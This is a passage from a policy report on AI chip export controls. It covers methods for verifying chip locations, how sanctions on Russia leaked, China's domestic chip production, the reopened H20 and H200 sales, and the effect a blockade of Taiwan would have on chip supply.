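| Inspecting data centres in person | Established | High |
| Asking customers at short notice to return chosen chips | New | High |
| Locating chips by signal delay | New | High |

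The last method uses reply times to check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that should be in Malaysia but whose reply takes too long would prompt an inspection. The method requires no visit and costs little, but it provides almost no information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

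In-person inspection is a stronger check, but it is slow and expensive, and inspectors can be deceived on site, as the Super Micro indictment alleges the defendants did. BIS also has too few staff for routine visits, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the administration's 2027 budget request of $450 million for the bureau would be enough. They would rather have exporters and independent auditors do much of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting auditors.

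The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require some form of checking and lets it choose the method (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). It could choose periodic audits, but Rehman objects that inspections on a known schedule give dishonest customers time to prepare. The American semiconductor industry's trade body called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*).

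If the act passes with the defence bill this month on those terms, checks might not begin until the end of 2027, and they would do little about chips already in China. But even imperfect checks that catch a few more shipments would raise q in the formula, and so raise the price in China.

### Russia's imports since 2022

Russia is a much larger test case. Western countries banned exports that had made up 36% of its pre-war imports by value, and China, Turkey and others did not join them. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses Russian customs records to compare banned flows, such as German bearings, with flows that stayed legal. Direct imports of the banned goods fell by 62%. Imports of the same products from friendly countries rose by about 150%, and nearly all of the increase was goods made elsewhere, mostly in the sanctioning countries. Total imports of the banned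 products still fell by 27%, so rerouting replaced only about half of the loss. Russian firms that had depended on those imports lost 14% of their revenue, and science and technology firms lost about 20%.

An important exception is the critical components used directly in weapons, for which the same study found no fall in imports. By contrast, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, finds that imports of 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry needs, including chips, have fallen by more than half in value. But it relies on data reported by Russia's trading partners, which have reason to hide such sales. An earlier edition (KSE Institute, 2026) says the method almost certainly misses some trade. The fall in these goods is therefore probably smaller than it appears.

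Official records of Russia's processor imports have become unreliable. According to TechSpot, they show imports falling from 537,000 in 2023 to 37,000 in 2024, yet a single Russian computer maker says it bought more than 120,000 processors in 2024.

Import values can also mislead. In December 2022 the US Commerce Department estimated that Russia's access to chips had fallen by nearly 70%, while Reuters found customs records showing that the declared value of chip imports had "risen sharply" (The Moscow Times, 2022). Higher prices could explain part of the contradiction. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* compares the value of Russia's integrated circuit imports with their weight, and finds that the value rose while the weight fell slightly. Russia was paying more for about the same quantity of chips or somewhat fewer. This pattern fits a leaky ban better than the American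 estimate or the customs values do alone.

*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) finds that Russia's import price index rose 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022, although countries outside the sanctions fully replaced two thirds of strategic products. By 2025 Russia was paying China about 300% more for war-critical goods than China's other customers paid. The premium across all suppliers, measured against world prices, stayed below 50% for most of the war and has recently shrunk. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such figures depend heavily on the method. Russia also paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better goods.

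China's premium is smallest for electronics, including integrated circuits, and much larger for machine tools. Much of Russia's processor supply now comes through Hong Kong and is probably still Western-made. Ordinary chips therefore seem to leak at a far lower markup than AI accelerators, which cost Chinese buyers at least two and a half times the American price. Many firms make and resell millions of ordinary chips, while one company sells most accelerators and knows many of its large customers.

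Some of the damage to Russia came before the bans. Most sanctions took effect in March and April 2022, but governments kept adding products. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) found that direct trade in these later products fell by 34% relative to comparable trade while it was still legal, and was down 47% after the sanctions applied. It found no sign that Russian buyers stocked up directly from the sanctioning countries. Exporters probably stopped investing in customers they expected to lose. By its estimate, the escalation after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion by the end of 2023, and two thirds of that reduction was in trade that was not banned.

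A restriction can therefore start to limit sales before it takes legal effect, but this does not always happen. Chinese chipmakers stockpiled tools in the months before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. ASML and the Japanese toolmakers welcomed the orders, whereas many Western firms wanted to leave Russia anyway. In a war over Taiwan, sellers would probably behave more as they did towards Russia.

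### Leakage under a blockade or pressure on neutral countries

A navy can enforce a ban better than customs officers at home. The worst collapse in American trade came in 1814, under a British naval blockade, not during Jefferson's embargo. Trade that year was about a tenth of its 1820 level.

Pressure on neutral countries also affected prices. Sugar was expensive in France and the Netherlands throughout the wars, but O'Rourke finds that raw cotton became expensive only after 1807, when Britain stopped neutral American ships from trading freely with the Continent. Until then, neutral ships had kept the supply going. The change hurt neutral countries too. In Sweden, textiles were 118% more expensive relative to the country's iron exports in 1807–12 than before the wars, although Heckscher had argued that British goods shut out of other markets would pile up there and be cheap.

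A blockade of China's ports would affect the chip trade less than blockade affected the cotton trade. Freight is a trivial part of the cost of a $3 million server, and China would still have airports and long land borders. Leakage would depend more on whether neighbouring countries cooperated and whether chips reached them. Washington can put pressure on Nvidia instead of on every port, an option Napoleon did not have. Ten days after the November 2026 rule, Nvidia told its partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Legitimate buyers there also lose their supply, much as Sweden did.

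Threats work less well against large neutral countries. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry, and the premium Russia paid China did not immediately change. But in a war, China would have no supplier as large as it has been for Russia. It would depend on smaller countries that Washington can press more easily, and on Russia, which is short of chips itself. Leakage to China would therefore probably be smaller than leakage to Russia has been.

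Even so, a small leak might supply enough chips for weapons. A government at war can outbid civilian buyers, which may be why Russia's imports of weapons components held up while its civilian firms shrank. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 280,000 AI chips into China in 2025. If a war cut that by 90%, the remaining 28,000 a year could still run a lot of military software, but they would be too few for China to keep up with American companies in training new models.

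## How a restricted country replaces what it cannot buy, and whether it comes back

Smuggling can narrow the price gap for a restricted good within months, but replacing the good with one made at home usually takes years. A country that succeeds no longer needs smugglers, and its buyers may not return to their old suppliers when the ban ends.

### How scarcity builds a rival

Take again the invented chip whose price in country B rose from $31,500 to $54,000 in the first year of a ban. A firm in B that can make an equivalent chip for $50,000 would have lost $18,500 on each sale before the ban. Now it earns $4,000, so it starts producing, and its costs fall as its engineers find and correct faults. If the cost falls by a fifth each time the firm's total output to date doubles, then after n doublings

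cost = $50,000 × 0.8ⁿ.

That gives $40,000 after one doubling, $32,000 after two and $25,600 after three.

If the firm has completed three doublings when the ban ends, it can undercut imports priced at $31,500. After only one doubling, it would need a tariff of at least $8,500 a chip to compete, and its owners and workers would have good reason to ask the government for it, much as American manufacturers sought protection after the embargo of 1807.

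Smuggling slows this process, because smuggled chips compete with domestic ones. In the invented example, smuggling brings the price in B down to $28,000 by the third year, and a firm whose cost is still $32,000 would lose money again. Foreign chips also keep improving. If makers in country A supply the same computing power for 30% less each year, imports would cost about $15,400 after two years without a ban. The firm in B would then need more than five doublings to match them.

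Investors also have to guess how long the ban will last, because a chip factory takes years to pay for itself. A government that wants a domestic chip industry can reduce their risk with subsidies, or by promising to keep imports out even if the other side lifts its ban.

### French cotton spinning under Napoleon's blockade

Governments choose which industries to protect and may pick ones that would have grown anyway, so it is hard to prove that protection builds an industry. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, avoids this problem by comparing regions of the French Empire during Napoleon's blockade. The same ban covered all of them, but war disrupted the short sea routes to northern France, and smugglers turned to longer ones, many of them through southern Europe. The north therefore gained more protection from British goods than the south, for reasons unrelated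 to how well either could spin cotton.

Juhász found that French regions that gained more protection from British trade between 1803 and 1815 added more mechanised spinning capacity than regions that stayed exposed to it. French spinners expanded even though raw cotton became very expensive during the blockade, as O'Rourke's prices show.

Regions that had built more capacity because of wartime protection still did more mechanised spinning decades after the blockade, and Juhász (2015) also found higher labour productivity in their spinning firms. Their industry produced more value per person up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

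Juhász (2014) also compared countries, because some of the growth in protected regions may have come at the expense of exposed ones, so a regional comparison cannot show how much the Empire as a whole gained. In 1850 France and Belgium, both part of the Empire until its fall, still had larger spinning industries than Continental countries without the same protection. France kept British cotton goods out for decades after 1815, which helps to explain the size of its industry but not the differences between French regions, since the same law covered all of them.

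Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that her result is a poor argument for protection today. Multinational firms now move technology and people easily, so a country may catch up faster than it could in the period she studied, and protecting a young industry makes sense only in a country behind the technological frontier. Her caution applies less to China than to most countries, because China is behind the frontier in chips and export controls are meant to stop the transfers she describes. The bigger difference from the case she studied is that Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery failed to keep the technology from its rivals, while no Chinese factory uses an EUV scanner in production.

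### What China makes for itself in 2026

The table shows how uneven China's progress has been. Epoch AI modelled the output of Huawei and Nvidia and used figures for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis also forecast the foundry SMIC's capacity in September 2025. The lithography figures come from James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Bernstein Research estimated the figure for all chipmaking tools, as cited in Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*.

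| Product | China in 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Huawei: 1.5 million, equal to 880,000 H100s | Nvidia: 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s |
| Advanced logic wafers | SMIC: 60,000 a month | 45,000 a month at the end of 2025 |
| Wafers for HBM | CXMT: 30,000 a month by the end of the year | 5,000 at the end of 2025; 100,000 forecast for 2028 |
| DUV lithography machines | About 5 a year | ASML: 130 a year |
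| All chipmaking tools | Chinese firms hold 28% of the home market | 52% forecast for 2028 |

Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia this year, each with about a seventh of the computing power. Huawei's total output of computing power will therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

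Even that output depends heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory that China can make in volume. The remaining 510,000, about a third, use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Its smuggling estimate is little more than a guess, since it is based on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

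Without foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Memory should then become less of a limit as the Chinese manufacturer CXMT expands, and each chip's lower performance will matter more. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

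Nobody outside the companies has a reliable figure for yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports only that SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips per wafer than TSMC does. A simple formula shows why this hurts AI chips most. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, then

yield = e^(−D × area),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work. Those chips measure 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, yield would be 18% for the 665-square-millimetre pieces of silicon in Huawei's 2025 AI chip and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre pieces in the Ascend 950. That is probably why Huawei made the pieces smaller, although it meant less silicon for computing.

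Lithography is the equipment China has the most trouble replacing. China began producing its own immersion DUV machines this summer, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Immersion machines are the more advanced kind of DUV machine, with water between the lens and the wafer. China also has an EUV prototype, but it has not yet made any chips.

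In the autumn the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts, but did not switch it on. ASML has used 250-watt sources in volume production since 2018. According to *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* in Tom's Hardware, the start-up also seems to measure its light at the plasma that produces it, while ASML measures further along. Experts quoted by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, the South Korean engineer Ahn Jin-ho, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

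Huawei also plans to make lithography matter less by stacking two or more layers of circuits, so that a chip with coarse features holds as many transistors per square millimetre as one with fine features. The machines that bond the layers are mostly outside the export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But Huawei doesn't plan to use stacking in an AI chip until 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser circuits two years earlier.

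Chinese firms now buy most of their AI chips at home, though estimates of the share vary. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect it to reach 90%. Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reported. Jensen Huang has put Nvidia's share at effectively zero, but that was too low for at least the three months to October 2026, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips to China. By comparison, Huawei's expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion for the year averages $3 billion a quarter. These shares exclude smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

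### Whether the controls sped this up

Nvidia has long argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese competitors. It has an obvious interest in this argument, but the evidence from customers supports it. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which used to buy mainly from Nvidia, placed many of the orders behind Huawei's forecast of $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly with help from Huawei's engineers. Epoch AI points out that such customers find faults in Huawei's software for its engineers to fix, and that Nvidia built much of its own lead this way. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, some American officials came to share Nvidia's view, concluding in late 2025 that selling the H200 could slow China's push for independence.

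The other side argues that China would have built the industry even without the controls. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chipmakers in 2014, and Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018, four years before the American controls on AI chips. They also argue that the controls are still slowing Huawei down. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated from the companies' published plans that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI finds a similar gap, but its estimate is not independent because it uses much the same specifications.

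Some of Huawei's recent growth also came from evading the controls rather than from domestic substitution. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company, and many of its 2025 AI chips contained TSMC silicon and South Korean memory. Sales of those chips are therefore not proof of Chinese manufacturing skill.

Huawei compensates for weak chips by wiring more of them together, so comparing single chips may understate what it can do. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. The Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan thinks such systems are narrowing the gap, according to Inc. Russia. But Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well distant chips in these systems communicate. Software also remains a weakness. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's chips, failed even with Huawei's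 engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's.

Separating the controls by product resolves much of the disagreement. The ban on Nvidia's best chips sent customers to Huawei, while the controls on tools, memory and foundry services limited what Huawei could make for them. Without any controls, Huawei would probably have far fewer buyers but better chips, made by TSMC with South Korean memory.

Prices are the best evidence on which effect is larger now. Dealers' quotes for B300 servers show that the price gap has widened over the past year. If Chinese chips had become a good replacement, buyers would have stopped bidding for Nvidia's and the gap would have closed. Huawei's chips are scarce too. The company raised the price of one version of the Ascend 950 by 60%, blaming a shortage of components. Four years after the first rules, the controls are still keeping computing power scarce in China,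 though they have also helped to create a domestic rival.

### Getting more from each chip

A country short of chips can also try to get more out of the ones it has. Let C be its computing power and A the efficiency of its algorithms, meaning how much useful work it gets from each unit of computing. Then

useful work = C × A.

Doubling A is as good as doubling the number of chips, and customs officers cannot stop it. DeepSeek's V4, for example, has up to a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) but uses only about 37 billion in each pass, which takes roughly a twenty-seventh of the arithmetic of using them all. This helps China less than it seems to, because the chips still have to hold all the parameters in memory, and fast memory is what China lacks most.

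Better software for running models can help as much. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, measured each chip in the same Nvidia rack producing either 1,920 or 9,228 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, depending on which program ran the model.

That last example used Nvidia chips, and American companies can use the faster program too. If both countries know the same methods, A cancels out, and a country with a tenth of the computing power still does a tenth of the work. DeepSeek published V4's weights in a format that also runs on Nvidia's chips. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that new methods that need less memory would ease Nvidia's shortage as well as Huawei's.

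Shared progress does shorten the delay, however. Suppose the unrestricted country has R times as much computing power, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year in both countries. If neither adds chips, the restricted country can do any given task after a delay of

ln R / ln g years.

If R is 10 and g is 3, both invented values, the restricted country is about two years behind. If g rises to 10, it is one year behind, even with the same gap in computing power. For a task with a fixed standard, such as recognising vehicles in drone footage, the controls may achieve only a short delay. They achieve more in a contest where only the best model counts, because the unrestricted country also keeps advancing.

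It is unclear which side finds new methods faster. Chinese engineers have a stronger reason to look for ways to use less computing power, but testing ideas takes computing power, and American companies have much more of it. A company can also hold on to an advantage for a while by keeping its methods secret.

### What happened when the H20 and H200 went back on sale

Washington has twice reopened sales of an AI chip to China after blocking them, which is the closest thing so far to a test of what happens when controls end. The table shows what Nvidia sold before and after.

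| Period | Position under American rules | Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | H20 allowed | $17.1 billion, all products, China and Hong Kong |
| Quarter to April 2025 | H20 needs a licence from 9 April | $4.6 billion of H20s |
| Quarter to July 2025 | No H20 licences | No H20s to China |
| Quarter to October 2025 | H20 licences granted in August | About $50 million of H20s |
| Quarter to July 2026 | H200 licences granted | H200s worth less than 1% of data-centre revenue |
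| Quarter to October 2026 | H200 licences granted | $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation |

The first figure comes from *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (Shilov), which also reports that Chinese companies spent more than $16 billion on H20s early in 2025, probably because they expected a ban. After the licence requirement arrived, Nvidia (2025) wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on unsold H20s and the parts it had agreed to buy for them.

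When sales reopened that summer, Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if political problems eased (Fortune, 2025). It sold about $50 million, at most 2.5% of that. Nvidia blamed both politics and stronger Chinese competition, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call.

The H20 episode can't show how much demand Nvidia had lost, because Beijing intervened within weeks. Chinese regulators summoned Tencent, ByteDance and other firms to question their H20 purchases and warn of security risks, according to Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*. In mid-September 2025 they reportedly told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering the chip. Customs officers then began inspecting shipments at major ports, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*.

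The American terms were also unclear, as the US government had still not published a rule in late August on the 15% share of the proceeds it wanted. The H20 was a weak chip, and some buyers may still have had stocks from the rush earlier that year.

### Lost demand or government terms

The H200 case is clearer because there are separate figures for what buyers wanted and what each government allowed. Sales cannot exceed the smallest of four numbers: how many chips buyers order, how many Nvidia can supply, how many the US licenses and how many China lets in.

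| Quantity | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders, December 2025 | More than 2 million H200s |
| Nvidia's stock, December 2025 | About 700,000 |
| American approvals by May 2026 | Nearly 880,000, including AMD's |
| Chinese approvals, reported July 2026 | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |

The figures for orders and stock come from Reuters, as cited in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Nvidia was asking about $27,000 a chip. An eight-chip H200 module cost around 15% less than on the grey market and about a quarter more than an H20 module, which has a sixth of the performance. Buyers found the price attractive, and the American conditions evidently did not deter them.

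Beijing's permission was the smallest of the four. In July 2026 officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should give priority to Chinese chips for running them. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

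These reports do not fully agree. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, but the $2.4 billion Nvidia reported would buy about 89,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high. In both cases, far fewer chips entered China than its companies had ordered.

Washington's slowness also mattered. It announced in December 2025 that it would allow the sales, but in February 2026 Nvidia had a licence for only small amounts and had not yet earned anything from the programme. By then Beijing had spent months steering companies towards Chinese suppliers.

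Nvidia ended the shipments itself in November 2026. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason. The company's forecasts exclude data-centre sales to China, but that alone is weak evidence that sales have ended, because Nvidia (2026) made the same assumption in August and then sold the $2.4 billion. This time Kress also said that the shipments had stopped.

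Meanwhile the price of an H200 server in mainland China had tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. Nvidia had offered an eight-chip module for about 1.5 million yuan the previous December. American rules explain part of the gap, since Washington had approved only ten Chinese buyers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. But with so many chips waiting in Hong Kong, much of the gap must now come from Beijing's import restrictions. Using it to measure American export controls would therefore overstate their effect.

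Demand for weaker Nvidia chips has held up as well. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, which American rules allow, for over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. A year earlier, some Chinese companies had refused to order a similar card because they thought it too expensive for what it could do and hoped for something better. One source said Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10% of the new orders. Buyers who expect such rationing often ask for more than they need, so the orders overstate demand. The price of H200 servers is better evidence that the shortage is real.

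Some demand will probably never return. Companies that have adapted their software to Huawei's chips would have to pay to switch back. Xu argues that Chinese chips are less powerful but that customers can count on getting them, an advantage after the reversals of 2025 and 2026. The loss should be greatest in running finished models, where Chinese chips do best and Beijing wants companies to use them. Yet Chinese companies want the RTX PRO 5500 mainly for that purpose, which suggests they are short of chips of every kind. For training, leading Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

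So far, Nvidia has lost its sales in China but not most of the demand for its chips. The two reopenings were a limited test, though, because Washington offered older chips, on conditions, and could have withdrawn the licences at any time. A company that feared another cut-off had reason to keep buying from Huawei even if it preferred Nvidia. Lifting the controls permanently would reduce that fear, but Beijing could still restrict imports.

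Beijing has let in some foreign chips while Chinese makers could not meet demand, and has kept out the rest to protect those makers. If it keeps to that policy, how much China buys after export controls are lifted will depend heavily on when they are lifted. In 2027, Chinese companies would probably buy as many Nvidia chips as Beijing allowed, and the shortage would give Beijing a reason to allow more. By the early 2030s, if Chinese memory and chip output grow as planned, Beijing would need imports less and would face a larger domestic industry asking it to keep them out. A war in the meantime would strengthen that industry's case, because Chinese leaders would have seen the danger of depending on an enemy's chips.

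## What a blockade of Taiwan would do to chip supply, and how long installed chips last

Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a blockade of the island would cut off American buyers. The US ban on selling them to China would stay in force, but there would be few new chips for it to cover. The balance of computing power between the two countries would then depend on how soon Taiwanese production restarted, how many chips China could make, and how long the chips already in data centres kept working.

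### Taiwan's share of advanced chips and packaging

Published figures for Taiwan's share of chipmaking range from under half to more than nine tenths because they measure different things. The research firm TrendForce found that Taiwan had 46% of the world's foundry capacity and 68% of advanced foundry capacity in 2023, as Semiconductor Digest reported. TrendForce counts any process of 16 nanometres or below as advanced. Smaller numbers denote newer processes, but some in this range are more than ten years old. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (van Gerven) puts Taiwan's share at 80% for processes that use EUV machines. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at over 90%. The TSMC figure matters most for export controls, though it now includes some chips made in Arizona.

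New factories elsewhere will reduce Taiwan's share only slowly. TrendForce expected the island to have 60% of advanced capacity in 2027 and the United States to have 17%, up from 12%. The research firm IDC forecast that foundry capacity would grow by 8.4% a year in the United States and 2.8% in Taiwan between 2025 and 2029, according to SemiMedia, but the United States starts from a much smaller base. In *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, Jacobs expects the country to have only about 10% of global output in 2030.

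TSMC has since expanded its construction plans. It is building 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The table lists its main new sites for advanced chips.

| Site | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nanometres | Since late 2025 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (two new fabs) | 3 nanometres | First half of 2027 and first half of 2028 |
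| Arizona, first fab | 4 nanometres | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nanometres | From the third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second fab | 3 nanometres | 2028 |

TSMC said in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it starts each new process in Taiwan because the factory has to work closely with the company's researchers. A blockade would therefore cut off the newest chips most completely.

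Packaging is an even tighter bottleneck. Chips made in America also have to go to Taiwan to be packaged, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit for a packaging plant in Arizona, Focus Taiwan reported. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July that a shortage of packaging was limiting his customers' growth, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He welcomed a competing packaging method, EMIB-T, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Until plants outside Taiwan can package AI chips in volume, a blockade could prevent most of the wafers made in Arizona from being turned into accelerators.

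Customers could not switch quickly to another foundry either. Samsung is building two factories in Texas and Intel is expanding in Arizona, but Wei estimates that it takes about five years to go from testing a new foundry's process to volume production. He has an interest in making TSMC sound irreplaceable, but Nvidia and AMD have stayed with it through a long shortage.

### Fuel, gases and spare parts

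In a blockade, Taiwan's chip factories would probably lose electricity before any other input. Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. Gas supplied 48% of its electricity in 2025, according to Miller's *Usines de puces électroniques*, and coal supplied about 30%. Taiwan stores only about 11 days of gas, while South Korea can store at least 52, according to Perfil's *Guerra en Irán pone en duda el suministro global de semiconductores*. Tankers en route to Taiwan usually hold a few more weeks' supply, but a blockade would keep them out. Without gas, Taiwan would lose about half its electricity, and once the coal ran out too, it would have little more than a fifth left.

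TSMC uses about 10% of Taiwan's electricity. Running its factories normally would take a fifth of Taiwan's supply if that supply fell by half, and half of it if the supply fell to a fifth of its current level. Fox News reported that FDD's researchers expect Taiwan's leaders would have to choose between hospitals and chipmakers within weeks. The factories also need steady power. During blackouts in 2021, TSMC had to use emergency generators to keep production going when the voltage dropped.

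Helium, which cools wafers and tools, is another weak point. Qatar supplied nearly 88% of Taiwan's helium imports in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). TSMC has its own safety stock, but the island has no strategic reserve (VnEconomy, *Ngành chip Đài Loan kêu gọi tích trữ helium, LNG*). Testing helium from a new supplier can take months.

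War in the Gulf tested these supplies in 2026 by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and cutting exports from Qatar, which had supplied a third of Taiwan's liquefied gas. Taiwan arranged to buy more gas from the United States and began the process of restarting two nuclear plants. *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) reported that Taiwan's energy supply was still stable in late July, after the fighting had spread to the Red Sea. TSMC's quarterly revenue rose from $35.9 billion in the first quarter to $46.7 billion in the third. Taiwan can apparently cope with losing a large supplier, but this is weak evidence about a blockade, which would stop tankers from every supplier.

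A blockade would be harder to enforce against helium and spare parts than against natural gas. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) points out that blockade runners have usually carried goods that are valuable for their size, and parts for lithography machines would fit that pattern. Liquefied natural gas needs large specialised tankers, which are almost impossible to hide, so a fab might get its spare parts and still have no electricity.

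A blockade of Taiwan would hurt chip buyers mainly by stopping production, because finished chips would be easy to fly out as long as China did not attack the aircraft. A C-17, an American military transport plane, can carry about 40 tons. If a boxed accelerator weighed two kilograms (an invented figure), one flight could carry about 18,000 of them.

### What the war games found

*Lights Out?* is the most detailed public study of a blockade. Cancian and his colleagues at CSIS ran 26 war games set in 2028. In the games, China declares an exclusion zone around Taiwan and orders ships to stop at Chinese ports for inspection. Taiwan resists, and nobody uses nuclear weapons. The researchers fixed in advance how much force each side could use in 21 games and let the players choose in the other five. For each week, the researchers calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many got through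 and how their cargo affected Taiwan's economy. The table combines results from *Lights Out?* and CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025).

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing reaches Taiwan | Gas runs out in about 10 days; electricity falls to 20% of normal by week 9 and 16% by week 26 |
| China uses submarines and mines, American forces stay out | Taiwan loses 40% of inbound ships |
| China attacks ships at sea, American forces escort convoys | Electricity falls to 35%, then recovers fully by week 20; convoys lose more than 100 merchant ships |
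| Players choose how much force to use | Two of five games end in general war |

If Taiwan's electricity fell to 20% of normal, all manufacturing would stop, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). CSIS estimates that an airlift of 860 flights a day could keep Taiwan's people alive if China did not interfere with the aircraft, but electricity might still be only 20% of normal.

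The games are more useful for showing what would run out, and in what order, than for predicting how a blockade would end. Most of them kept the level of force fixed, but a real government could escalate if it was losing. The games also tracked electricity rather than chips. In the convoy game, the fabs could have had full power again within five months, but only if Taiwan's government supplied them and China had not bombed the grid. If no ships got through, the government would probably cut power to the fabs well before week 9 to make the coal last.

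Estimates of the economic damage are much rougher. According to Jacobs, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, forecast in a 2022 report that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11%. The association was lobbying for chip subsidies that year. Fakti.bg's *Blockade of Taiwan Strait Could Paralyze Global Economy* repeats an estimate of more than $2 trillion in losses without explaining how it was calculated. Neither figure helps much in estimating how long AI chips would be scarce.

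### Inventories and the time to restart

TSMC held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, but that stock would not supply its customers for 87 days. The figure divides the value of all stock by the daily cost of production, so it includes raw materials and half-finished wafers, many of them in Taiwan. TSMC attributed the latest rise in inventory to the start of 2-nanometre production. The company checks the progress of customers' data centres to make sure its chips do not end up in storage. New accelerators would therefore probably stop reaching American data centres within a few months of the last shipment from Taiwan.

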